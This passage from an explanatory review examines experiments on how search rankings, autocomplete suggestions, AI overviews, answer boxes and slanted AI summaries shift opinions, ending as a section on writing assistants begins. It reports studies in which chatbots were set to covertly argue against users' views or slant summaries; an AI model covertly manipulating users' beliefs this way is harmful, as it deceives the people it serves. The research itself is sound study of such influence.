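Draws and colleagues published the average changes separately for each direction of slant, along with the share of participants' clicks that went to supporting pages.

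| Order of results | Attitude change, supporting side on top | Attitude change, opposing side on top | Gap | Clicks on supporting pages, by side on top (supporting / opposing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little bias | +0.13 | +0.11 | 0.02 | 53% / 49% |
| Moderate bias | +0.21 | +0.04 | 0.17 | 66% / 44% |
| Extreme bias | +0.50 | −0.17 | 0.67 | 74% / 32% |

The gap grows as the order becomes more slanted, and in the extreme condition it has a p-value of 0.01. The average absolute change barely reflects this pattern. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.67 points raises that average by only about 0.04, but with around 120 people in each condition, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.3 or more. The Bayes factor has the same weakness.

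The signed result suggests that ranking has an effect, so the study is poor evidence that it has none. The evidence for an effect is still weak, because the researchers had not planned this comparison, and its p-value of 0.01 would have missed the threshold of 0.006 that they set for their nine planned tests. More than half of the participants also had the same topic, obesity.

### What people read and where it was ranked

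Draws and colleagues mainly wanted to find out why a slanted ranking could change opinions. There are two possible causes. In an exposure effect, people click the top results, so they read mostly one side and move towards it. In an order effect, people give more weight to a page because it ranks higher, even when they have also read the other side. Suppose two people read the same four articles about zoos, two for and two against, from lists in opposite orders. An order effect would leave them with different opinions, whereas exposure alone should not.

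Epstein and colleagues attribute SEME largely to order effects. Epstein and Li add that people are conditioned to attend to high-ranking results and to trust them, because most searches are for simple facts and the right answer is nearly always at the top. But the group's experiments cannot separate the exposure effect of attending more to the top results from the order effect of trusting them more.

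The Delft experiment used balanced lists to separate the effect of the order of results from the effect of which pages people read, but this only partly worked. About 55% of participants clicked the first result, and only about 15% clicked any given result from the sixth down. Participants clicked 2.3 pages on average. In the extreme condition, the two groups therefore read very different mixtures of pages, so the gap in their attitudes is not evidence of an order effect.

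A better test comes from the 77 participants who read equal numbers of supporting and opposing pages. Among them, the side the ranking favoured made no detectable difference (p = 0.85). This is the most direct evidence against an order effect, but a true gap of half a point could easily go undetected in a sample of 77. People who choose to read both sides may also be unusually hard to sway, and counting clicks misses the titles and short extracts that people read on the results page.

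Exposure has better support. Among the 344 people who clicked at least one result, those who read a larger share of supporting pages moved further towards the supporting view (r = 0.34). Participants' initial attitudes did not predict which side they clicked on, which makes it less likely that the correlation arose because people chose pages matching a view they were already moving towards.

A rough calculation suggests that exposure could account for most of the gap. Given the spread of answers and clicks, a correlation of 0.34 means that someone who clicked only supporting pages would be about 1.3 points more favourable than someone who clicked only opposing ones. In the extreme condition, the two groups' shares of supporting clicks differed by 42 percentage points, which would produce about 0.55 points of the observed 0.67-point gap.

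The choice of remedy depends on the cause. If exposure causes most of the effect, a search engine does not need to balance the two sides at every rank, and Draws and colleagues suggest balancing the first page as a whole. That might not be enough, because every participant in their study had a balanced first page, and those in the extreme condition still read mostly one side. The few results people click have to be balanced, or something has to get people to read further, as the labels did in 2017.

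### Evidence from other teams

Ziems and colleagues, at Stanford, Georgia Tech and Meta, ran a similar test to check a new automatic measure of ranking bias. American participants rated their agreement with a position on a seven-point scale, saw up to ten results in either the most slanted or the most balanced order, and then rated their agreement again. Some saw real web pages and others saw articles written by an AI model.

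Slanted rankings had no significant effect on participants as a whole. The estimated shift towards the favoured side was 0.14 points for real pages (p = 0.25) and 0.06 for AI-written ones (p = 0.67). Among the 118 people who clicked at least one result, the shift was 0.37 points (p = 0.03). The extreme Delft condition showed a similar shift of about a third of a point in each direction.

People who opened nothing were less affected, as we would expect if exposure drives the effect. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more open to changing their minds. The estimate for all participants is a fairer measure of how ranking affects an average user, and it is small and could be zero.

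Experiments on health searches have found similar effects. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) summarizes the main finding, which is that people are less likely to answer a question correctly when the results lean towards incorrect information, and more likely when they lean towards correct information. Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, describe similar work by Pogacar and co-workers, as well as a study by Ghenai and co-workers, who asked people to think aloud while they searched and found that their decisions tended to follow the majority of the results. These studies are independent evidence that search results can change beliefs, but they are mainly evidence about the mix of results. Draws and colleagues point out that in the earlier demonstrations of SEME, one view always had a majority on the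 first page, so either the order of the results or their mix could explain the effect.

Wang and Liu, at the University of Oklahoma, tested longer search sessions using topics and documents from the Delft researchers. Their 1,321 participants each made three searches on one topic, such as homework or school uniforms. Some result pages ranked documents that agreed with the participant's existing view first, some ranked opposing documents first, and others were balanced. Neither the number of slanted result pages nor their place in the session significantly affected how attitudes changed overall. Participants moved about 0.8 points towards neutral on average, nearly all of it after the first search.

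This counts against the idea that slanted results gradually harden people's opinions, at least within one session. It is weaker evidence against SEME, for three reasons. The researchers excluded people with neutral views, whom Epstein's group considers most susceptible. The slanted pages mostly reinforced views that were already strong, and someone at the end of the scale cannot move further out. Participants also had to open at least three results per search, more than most people in the Delft experiment chose to open.

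The most recent result counts against a large effect. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 Americans a search page and an AI-generated podcast on the same topic, in either order. They reused the extreme ranking from Delft and added more divisive topics such as abortion and gun control. Among the 240 people who saw the search page first, both slanted lists moved attitudes away from the side ranked on top, compared with a mixed list. The shift was 0.16 points when the supporting side was on top and 0.35 points when the opposing side was. Neither shift is distinguishable from zero, but together they are hard to reconcile with a true gap as large as the 0.67 points seen in 2021.

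One difference that may explain this is that the search page also carried a short AI overview of all ten results, five from each side, so people could learn both sides' arguments without clicking anything. The researchers did not test the page without the overview, so this explanation is only a guess.

The podcasts are a useful comparison because listeners could not easily skip to one side. Among people who heard the podcast first, one focused on the supporting side moved attitudes 0.64 points further toward support than a balanced one did. A podcast focused on the opposing side moved them 0.44 points the other way, although that estimate could be due to chance. Slanted content had a clearer effect than balanced content in a slanted order, as one would expect if exposure is the main cause.

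### Existence, size and cause

Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that one-sided search results can shift the answers of people with no firm view. Even Draws and colleagues accept the earlier demonstrations of this effect and ask what causes it. The main dispute is about how large the effect is. The experiments used different scales, but the gap between groups that saw opposite slants can be expressed as a share of each scale's length.

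| Experiment | What the slanted lists looked like | Gap between opposite slants |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, no warning | First 15 of 30 results on one side | 28% |
| Epstein and Li, three topics | 30 results, from one side to the other | 19–25% |
| Draws and colleagues, extreme bias | First 5 of 10 results on one side | 11% |
| Ziems and colleagues, real pages, all participants | Most slanted order of up to 10 results | about 5%, could be zero |
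| Wang and colleagues, search page first | First 5 of 10 results on one side, plus an AI overview | −9%, could be zero |

The largest gaps all come from Epstein's group, but the group also used the strongest treatment. In its experiments, a participant could read two full pages of results without seeing anything from the other side. The British experiment used the 15 pages that most strongly favoured each candidate. In the Delft lists, the first result from the other side came sixth, and there were no strongly worded pages because several topics had none. Epstein and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound, and the independent results are consistent with that. For a milder slant on an issue people have already heard about, the best estimate is a much smaller shift, and the data do not rule out zero.

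Exposure has reasonable support from several designs as the cause of the ranking effect. None of these studies has shown an effect of order when what people read is held constant, but the 77 balanced readers are too few to rule one out. A proper test would have everyone read the same pages in a randomized order and measure movement towards the favoured side.

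## Query suggestions: how search autocomplete can steer what people look up

If rankings change opinions mainly by changing what people read, a search engine could also change opinions by changing what people search for. Suppose someone types "tim kaine", Hillary Clinton's running mate in 2016, and the search box suggests "tim kaine scandal". If they click it, they will probably see more about scandals than otherwise, even if the ranking is fair.

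A suggestion can shift an opinion only if it changes the query and the new query brings up results that leave the person with a different view. People ignore most suggestions, and a click often changes nothing. According to *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026), people mainly use suggestions to save time typing or when they are less sure what they are looking for. Someone who was going to type "scandal" anyway has not been steered. Even when a suggestion changes the query, the results may be much the same, or a search for a scandal may lead to articles that debunk it.

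The average shift in opinion equals the share of searches a suggestion changes multiplied by the shift each changed search causes. If a suggestion changes one search in ten, and each changed search moves opinion by 20 points, the average shift is 2 points.

### Which suggestions people click

Robert Epstein's group first studied only clicks on suggestions, in four experiments. *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (Epstein, 2017) summarizes them, and *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Aries and colleagues, 2023) gives the details. The 2023 paper is a preprint that Epstein attached to his Senate testimony, and the final article appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* (2024). Participants saw lists of suggestions on a survey page and either chose the one they would be most likely to click or typed their own query.

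In the first experiment, 609 people saw search suggestions for Kaine and for his Republican opponent, Mike Pence. The word "scandal" drew 41.6% of clicks, while "office" drew 7.2% when it replaced "scandal" in the same list. The researchers attribute this to negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad things than to good or neutral ones. Party loyalty also affected clicks, as liberals chose "scandal" 54% of the time for Pence but only 22% for Kaine. A negative suggestion therefore tends to attract people who already dislike the candidate, which limits how many votes it can change.

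The group's most quoted figure is that negative suggestions can draw 10 to 15 times as many clicks as neutral ones. It comes from undecided voters in this experiment, who clicked "scandal" 57 times and "office" 4 times. The ratio for all participants was 5.8. "Office" is also a dull alternative, and the ratio fell to 2.6 in the second experiment, which compared "scandal" with a wider range of neutral words.

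The third experiment used words that were about equally common and equally exciting. Participants imagined looking up Donald Trump's grandfather, and "suicide" received 45% of clicks, while the other words averaged 10% each. This is good evidence that people click on some negative words far more than on other words, but negativity bias may not explain the whole difference. A suicide in the family is also more surprising than alternatives such as "fashion" or "holiday".

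The fourth experiment does not support the group's further conclusion that four suggestions is the best number for controlling what people search for. People chose the negative suggestion 51% of the time from lists of two, 39% from lists of four and 23% from lists of eight, so two worked best. The researchers arrived at four by plotting these figures against the share of people who clicked any suggestion, rescaling both curves and finding where they crossed. They also pointed out that Google usually showed four suggestions on computers from 2010 to 2017.

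Between 70% and 84% of participants in that experiment chose a suggestion instead of typing a query. On real search engines, people click a suggestion in about 23% of searches, according to marketing data that the preprint cites. A survey question that asks people to study a list and pick from it will overstate how often they choose a suggestion while typing.

### From clicks to votes

The fifth experiment measured voting preferences. Epstein's group has published two versions of it, one in the preprint and one in an earlier conference paper by Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), also called *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*. Both followed the procedure of the ranking experiments, with the same mock search engine and Australian politicians. This time, though, most participants saw one candidate's name in the search box and had to click one of four suggestions below it before they saw any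 results. A positive suggestion led to results that favoured the named candidate, and a negative suggestion led to results that favoured the rival. A comparison group saw no suggestions and went straight to slanted results.

The preprint reports only relative increases (VMP), but readers can work out the vote counts from its separate figures for men and women. These counts also match the preprint's significance tests.

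| Suggestions shown | VMP, 2018 paper | VMP, preprint | Votes for the candidate, before → after (preprint) | Shift in points (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 39.6% | 48 → 67 of 83 | +22.9 |
| Four positive | 35.6% | 48.9% | 45 → 67 of 91 | +24.2 |
| Three positive, one negative | 1.8% | −7.5% | 40 → 37 of 84 | −3.6 |
| Four negative | −43.4% | −40.5% | 37 → 22 of 82 | −18.3 |

A single negative suggestion eliminated the candidate's gain in both versions because it drew so many clicks, over 40% in the 2018 paper and 45.2% in the preprint. Nearly half the group therefore read results that favoured the rival, which roughly offset the effect on those who read results favouring the candidate.

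The best estimate of what hiding a negative suggestion could achieve comes from comparing four positive suggestions with three positive and one negative. In the preprint, the difference is about 28 points (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 43). This large effect is based on votes that participants reported after a search, not on a projection from click rates.

But participants in the experiment could not ignore the suggestions or type something else. If people use a suggestion in only 23% of searches, and the other searches are unaffected, the 28 points shrink to about 6 per search. The researchers also decided in advance which results each suggestion would lead to, and chose the same one-sided lists that had produced large shifts before. Results were similar for people who saw no suggestions and people who saw four positive ones, which suggests that the lists caused the whole effect.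 On a real search engine, adding "scandal" to a politician's name might change the results much less.

Neither version supports the 2018 paper's claim that all this happens "without people's awareness". The preprint reports that 37% of the people who saw suggestions appeared to notice bias in the search results, and that the researchers did not ask about bias in the suggestions.

The relationship between the two versions is unclear. The 2018 paper has 661 participants. The preprint has 340, recruited from 19 September 2017, the day the group says it submitted a summary of the earlier results to a conference. The two may therefore be separate experiments, in which case the preprint reports a successful repeat by the same team, but it does not mention an earlier run.

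### The 90/10 claim

Both versions say that manipulating suggestions can turn a 50/50 split among undecided voters into a 90/10 split ("more than" 90/10 in the preprint), but no group of participants shifted that far. The group that saw four positive suggestions began almost evenly split and ended at 74/26. The group that saw no suggestions ended at 81/19, but it had started at 58/42.

Epstein, Mohr and Martinez got to 90/10 by adding the 35.6% gain in the group shown four positive suggestions to the 43.4% loss in the group shown four negative ones. They treated the total, 79.0%, as a winning margin of nearly 80 points, about the same as in a 90/10 split. But when voters start evenly split, VMP is already the winning margin, as the researchers explain in an appendix to the preprint, so a VMP of 35.6% means a final split of about 68/32.

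Adding the two figures could make sense if every voter searched for both candidates and each search had its full effect. No participant searched for both. In the experiment, a positive suggestion about one candidate and a negative one about the other led to the same list of pages, so a second search would mostly have repeated the first. Even if the second search had won over the same proportion of the rival's remaining supporters, the preprint's split would have reached only about 85/15. The calculation also assumes that all four suggestions for the rival are negative. With one negative suggestion, the rival lost only 3.6 points.

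The preprint's sum, which adds the 48.9% for four positive suggestions to the 39.6% for *no suggestions*, is harder to defend. Both groups moved towards the favoured candidate, and the second group never saw the manipulation that the claim is about. This may be a mistake, since adding the figure for four negative suggestions instead would have given almost the same total.

The error carries over into the preprint's estimate that biased suggestions and results might have shifted 1.48 to 2 million votes to Clinton in 2016. The researchers estimate that 3.7 to 5 million undecided voters would click on suggestions and, citing the 90/10 figure, assume that 40% of them would change their vote. The measured shift of 24 points would instead give 0.9 to 1.2 million votes. That estimate is still far too confident, because it assumes Americans knew as little about Clinton and Trump as about two Australian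 politicians. In the Indian ranking experiment, where people knew the candidates, the shift was under 4 points.

Epstein, Aries and colleagues argue that hundreds of biased searches over several months would make the effect larger. They might, but Wang and Liu suggest that people may reach a saturation point after the first search in a session.

### Independent evidence

No group outside Epstein's appears to have published a test of whether search suggestions change opinions or votes. However, Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested whether changing the query is enough to change beliefs. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to run one of two opposite searches on Google, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinion. (A few people searching for caffeine got a balanced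 query instead.)

On all six topics, people's views differed in the direction of the query they had run. The standardised effect ranged from 0.29 for future crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. People rated caffeine's health effects at 5.06 on a seven-point scale after searching for its benefits and 3.51 after searching for its risks. In another experiment, 52% of students who had looked up the benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had looked up the risks.

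Participants might have treated the assigned query as a hint about the right answer, so the researchers showed 251 other people identical search results but told them the results came from different caffeine queries. Their beliefs did not differ detectably, whichever query they were told. The sample was small enough that a small effect could have been missed, but not one as large as the original, so the search results must have caused most of the original effect.

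This fills one of the gaps in Epstein's experiments, because the results came from Google and nobody had arranged them to favour a side. When Leung and Urminsky let people write their own queries on the six topics, only 9% to 34% of the queries leaned one way, depending on the topic, so suggestions could turn many neutral searches into one-sided ones.

But the researchers told people what to search for, so the experiments cannot show how often a suggestion would change a query. The experiments also did not involve candidates, and people may have firmer views about candidates than about caffeine. A full test would vary the suggestions in a working search box, let people ignore them, show real results and then measure opinions.

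### The 2016 dispute over Hillary Clinton

Epstein's group began these experiments after a public argument about Google. On 9 June 2016, the YouTube news channel SourceFed posted a video accusing the company of altering its suggestions to help Hillary Clinton, whose use of a private email server the FBI was then investigating. For "Hillary Clinton ind", Google suggested "Indiana" but not "indictment", according to The Week's *Google denies charges that it biases search results*. Bing and Yahoo both suggested "indictment". But all three completed "Donald Trump rac" with phrases containing "racist". Business Insider's *'If this is true, it is a disgrace'* repeated the test and got very similar results.

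Epstein's group recorded a starker example that August. For "hillary clinton is", Yahoo gave ten negative suggestions and Bing gave eight suggestions, seven of them negative. Google's only two suggestions were "hillary clinton is winning" and "hillary clinton is awesome".

Google denied favouring any candidate. Its vice president Tamar Yehoshua said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that autocomplete avoids completing a person's name with offensive or disparaging terms, whoever that person is. A test reported by Business Insider supports this. Google completed "Bernie Madoff cri" with "cricket", although Madoff was one of the most famous criminals in America. This policy explains why "crime" was missing for Clinton, but not why "racist" appeared for Trump. The filter had gaps, which can favour one side even if nobody intends them to.

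The Google engineer Matt Cutts said, in posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable, that many people looking for negative material about Clinton typed only her first name. He showed that typing "hillary in" brought up "hillary indictment" as the first suggestion. This counts against the theory that Google was hiding the subject, but it is also consistent with a filter that acts mainly on full names, though Cutts did not say so.

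The search marketer Mike King (2016) offered another explanation in *Dr. Epstein, You Don’t Understand How Search Engines Work*. He argued that the search engines' suggestions should differ because their users do, with Bing's tending to be older. He admitted that he did not know whether those users searched for more negative things about Clinton. He also noted that Yahoo's search ran on Bing, which makes the agreement between them weaker evidence against Google than it looks. But his claim that search volume entirely determines suggestions cannot be right, since Google itself said that it filters them. King also disputed Google's account, saying that negative suggestions for Clinton existed but were few and had little search volume.

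Two weeks after the video, PolitiFact rated the accusation "Mostly False" in *Did Google adjust its autocomplete algorithm to hide Hillary Clinton's problems?* (Graves, 2016). In late September, Fortune tried "hillary clinton cri" again and reported the opposite of the June pattern. Neither a lasting policy of protecting Clinton nor a filter that worked the same way all year would predict that reversal.

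The evidence shows that Google's suggestions for Clinton were sometimes much more favorable than its competitors' and that some filtering took place, but not that Google intended to help her. Both sides relied on a few hand-picked searches, which cannot show how the suggestions leaned overall. According to *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians*, outsiders still do not know exactly how search engines filter suggestions, or whether they do it automatically or in response to removal requests. People outside the search company can also slant the suggestions by deliberately submitting large numbers of searches.

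## AI summaries: when the search page gives the answer

An AI summary can influence someone who never leaves the search page, whereas rankings and query suggestions influence people mainly by sending them to some pages and not others. Google calls its version an AI Overview and usually places it above the list of results.

A summary also hides choices that are visible in a list. A reader with ten results can see that the first two disagree and wonder why one ranks higher. A summary merges its sources into one account, so the reader can't tell which pages were left out or how the rest were weighted. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which analyzed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025, found less variety in AI answers than in ordinary results in every category of information.

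If the ranking effect occurs mostly because people read only one side, a slanted summary could be as influential as a slanted list. That depends on whether people stop reading after the summary.

### How often people click past the answer

The best evidence on clicks comes from a field experiment on ordinary Google searches. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited about 1,000 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up for one randomly chosen group, and left the page unchanged for the control group. Over 95% of each group noticed no change or were unsure.

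Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, the control group clicked through to an outside site 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overviews the extension had removed. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike.

When a search shows an AI overview, people click through to a site about 28% of the time. More than half of these searches would have ended without a click anyway, so the overview lowers the click rate by 18 percentage points. Across all searches, including those without an overview, overviews prevent a click in about 8 of every 100. Links inside overviews make up for little of this loss. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen estimate that these links account for about 8% of all clicks.

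People's accounts of their own habits are different. In the interviews for *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, about a third of participants commented on the overviews. Five said they skipped them, and nobody reported ending a search there. People may search more carefully when an interviewer is watching, or when the question concerns their health.

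An AI answer on a search page can reduce clicks on ordinary results without narrowing what people read. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment run on 37,561 Washington Post readers from 1 October to 7 November 2024. Some readers saw an AI answer above the usual results when they searched the site. The share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, but clicks on articles cited in the answer rose by 14 points and follow-up searches by 11. These readers opened slightly more articles overall and encountered a wider range of topics.

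This is encouraging, but it concerns the range of topics, and someone can read about many topics while getting only one view of each. Lee and colleagues did not measure opinions, and they counted an answer as consumed whenever it appeared on screen. All the cited articles came from the same newspaper, so following a link did not take readers to an unfamiliar site.

### Answer boxes and voice assistants

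Before AI Overviews, Google had featured snippets, which it introduced in 2014. These boxes appear above the results and show an extract from a single page. According to research cited in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, snippets appeared on 12.3% of 112 million searches and cut clicks on the first result from 26.0% to 19.6%.

That paper, published by Robert Epstein's group in 2022, reports three experiments with 1,736 Americans. The procedure was much the same as in the group's ranking experiments and used the same two Australian politicians. In the first experiment, all 421 participants saw search results slanted towards one candidate, and half of them also saw an answer box with the same slant. The difference between the halves measures how much the box adds to the effect of the slanted results. In the third experiment, participants asked a simulated Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, questions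 and heard a single answer to each.

Across the first two experiments, answer boxes shifted preferences by up to 38.6%. One spoken answer shifted them by more than 40%, and several answers with the same slant shifted them by more than 65%. These figures are relative increases (VMP), so from an even split they would be about 19, 20 and 33 percentage points. The slanted results alone had a VMP of 44.1%.

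The findings suggest that a single answer can influence people about as much as a whole page of slanted search results. But the candidates were unfamiliar and participants answered the final questions right after searching, which also limited the group's earlier work.

Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, ran an independent test with more familiar topics and a balanced page. Their 182 participants held mild or neutral views on whether obesity is a disease, whether students should wear uniforms or whether intellectual property rights should exist. Each person saw a featured snippet that took one side, followed by nine results that alternated between the two sides. For each topic, the top four places always went to the four pages used for the snippets, so the groups differed mainly in which of those pages was featured.

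Attitudes rose by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale when the snippet was in favour and fell by 0.28 when it was against. The 0.83-point gap between the two groups is 14% of the scale's length, slightly more than the 11% in the Delft experiment that listed all five results for one side first. Only 17.6% of participants clicked on anything, so most of the effect must have come from what they read on the search page.

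Participants also picked up the snippet's reasoning. Among 99 people who had not already used its type of argument (economic or moral, for example), 32 did so afterwards. Bink and colleagues compare this with the one in seven expected by chance, which assumes that all seven types of argument are equally likely to come to mind. That assumption is doubtful because fairness is a more obvious consideration than ecology for school uniforms, for example.

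### Opposite summaries of the same results

The main experiment on AI summaries is in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, by Xu, Dash and colleagues. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Participants could read the headlines and extracts but not click on them.

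The researchers had an AI model write two summaries of about 100 words for each topic, one covering only the benefits and the other only the harms. Four groups saw one of these summaries, at the top or in the middle of the page, and a control group of 396 saw none. Participants answered questions only once, after seeing the page. They rated the product or practice on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial, and said how likely they were to use it and whether they supported a related policy.

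| Outcome (scale of 1 to 6) | No summary | Benefit summary | Harm summary | Average of the two summary groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 3.43 | 3.81 (d = 0.25) | 3.05 (d = −0.27) | 3.43 |
| Intention to use | 3.45 | 3.59 (d = 0.09) | 3.10 (d = −0.21) | 3.35 |
| Policy support | 2.18 | 2.25 (d = 0.04) | 1.84 (d = −0.23) | 2.05 |

Attitudes moved about 0.4 points towards the summary's position, whichever side it took. The gap between the two summary groups was 15% of the scale, close to the figure for featured snippets. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether the page had included an AI summary, but excluding them did not change the pattern.

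Only the harm summaries clearly shifted intentions and policy support. However, when Xu and colleagues directly compared the sizes of the effects of warnings and praise, the difference was not significant for either outcome (p = 0.27 for intentions and 0.10 for policy support), so the data do not establish that warnings are more persuasive.

The policy result is also hard to interpret. The paper describes the measure as support for restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk. By that description, the table would mean that learning about the harms made people *less* willing to restrict the product. The paper's conclusion holds only if higher scores indicate less support for restrictions.

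The gap in attitudes between the benefit and harm groups was 0.97 points with the summary at the top and 0.57 with it in the middle. Top placement therefore made the effect about 70% larger, although the estimate is imprecise. Placement explained only about 0.4% of the variation in attitudes that the study's other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.004). But attitudes to raw milk or fluoride vary widely for many reasons, so even a useful effect explains only a small share. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

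*First Impressions*, a shopping experiment, also found that position matters. Its 278 participants rated products after reading an AI summary and customer reviews, one after the other. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. This suggests that reading the original material can undo a first impression, but most people who see an AI overview on Google do not click through to a source.

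The effect extends to at least one political subject. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants received AI search answers that favoured or opposed the system, in a neutral or flattering tone. The slant strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about the system, which fits the pattern in the ranking experiments. Trust in AI weakened the effect of slanted information in this experiment but generally went with larger effects in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, who measured trust only after people had seen the page.

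### Is it the slant or the extra information?

Comparing a slanted summary with no summary mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of reading an extra 100 words. Jakesch and colleagues' test of slanted writing assistants had a similar problem. The researchers argue that the summaries added no information because the AI model wrote them only from text already on the page. But repetition and emphasis can also persuade. Someone who read both the benefit summary and the whole page read the case for raw milk twice and the case against it once.

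Here too, the opposite slants help to separate the two effects, and the published averages are enough to estimate each one.

Effect of having a summary = average of the two summary groups − control = 3.43 − 3.43 = 0

Effect of slant = half the gap between them = (3.81 − 3.05) / 2 = 0.38 points

Slant therefore appears to explain the whole shift in attitudes. The first estimate has a margin of error of about 0.16 points, so a small general effect is still possible. For policy support, the same calculation gives a slant effect of about 0.2 points and a general drop of about 0.14 points, though the drop is not clearly different from zero. If the drop is real, it would nearly cancel the slant effect of benefit summaries, which would explain why they seemed to have no effect on policy support.

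This calculation assumes that both summaries were equally slanted and that having a summary affects both groups equally. Adding a group that sees a neutral summary would test those assumptions and reveal effects that don't show up in averages. For example, a balanced summary might draw people on both sides towards the middle, or weaken the effect of a slanted ranking below it, as may have happened in the 2026 experiment that paired slanted rankings with a balanced AI overview.

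A neutral summary is also the fairest baseline when a search engine will show a summary anyway, because the choice is between a slanted summary and a balanced one. However, defining balance is as hard here as it is for an equal-time rule in rankings.

No published experiment on search pages appears to include a neutral-summary group, but two chatbot experiments come close. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes one by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues, who gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Participants read Wikipedia's text, an AI summary written in response to a neutral request, or AI summaries deliberately given a liberal or conservative slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

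On a five-point scale from conservative to liberal, readers of the Wikipedia text averaged 3.47 on related political questions, and readers of the ordinary AI summary averaged 3.57. Both groups read about the same events, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of framing. The difference is only 2.5% of the scale's length, and the researchers chose obscure events because they expected little effect for famous ones. The ordinary summary was itself being tested for a political lean, so it isn't a neutral control. Google's summaries may lean as well. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes them as neither uniform nor neutral.

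The second experiment does have a balanced group. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. They told the chatbot to present social media more positively to some participants and to give the rest a balanced account of its pros and cons. The positive version made opinions more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, compared with about 0.25 for each slanted summary in the search experiment. Three weeks later, the difference between the two groups was 0.101, or 60% of the original. Slant can therefore change opinions even when everyone gets an AI answer on the same subject.

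Labeling a text as AI-generated seems to have little effect on how much it persuades readers. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies. Their support moved by 9.74 points on average, and the shift did not differ significantly whether the researchers attributed the message to an AI model, a human expert or nobody. Those messages argued openly for a position, but the result suggests that labeling a summary as AI-generated would not protect readers from its slant.

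When an accurate, balanced summary changes someone's mind, that person has learned something rather than been manipulated. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports British trials with 2,858 people in which chatbots taught people as much about politics as searching for themselves did.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers showed people slanted text and asked for their opinions soon afterwards. Velez and colleagues tested hidden slant under more natural conditions in their main experiment. They built a working chatbot with web search and gave people four weeks to get used to it, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever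 it fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069). On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effect was about 1 percentage point (interval from −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

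This is partly because the message reached few people. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to create more openings. Even among people who received the message, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A typical conversation that mentioned basic income contained about 54 words on it, and the user had usually come to discuss something else.

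The influence may also fade with time. Among people whose chats had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14. This is only a hint, because the researchers did not control who had a recent opening.

A search summary has an advantage over this chatbot because it appears when someone has just asked about the subject, and all of it is on topic. The eight-week result therefore probably understates how much a slanted summary could sway someone who searches for a policy or candidate. It may better estimate the effect across all users, most of whom seldom ask about either. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

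Hidden slant also hurt the provider, because people in the persuasion group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. However, they did not use it less during the experiment.

Nobody appears to have published a similar test of slanted summaries on a real search engine. The extension that Agarwal and Sen used to delete overviews could be adapted to replace them with balanced or slanted ones. Researchers could then measure opinions weeks later among people who had chosen their own searches and were free to scroll past the overview.

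## Writing suggestions: when the tool finishes your sentence

People who accept an AI writing suggestion put their own name to it, whereas they only read an AI summary. Someone halfway through a sentence about school exams sees grey text that completes it, presses the tab key, and has made an argument that a machine supplied. The writer may come to believe the argument, or may publish it without changing their own view, which gives readers a wrong idea of what people think. Researchers have evidence for both effects, though the evidence on belief comes mostly from one group.

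### A slanted assistant and a post about social media

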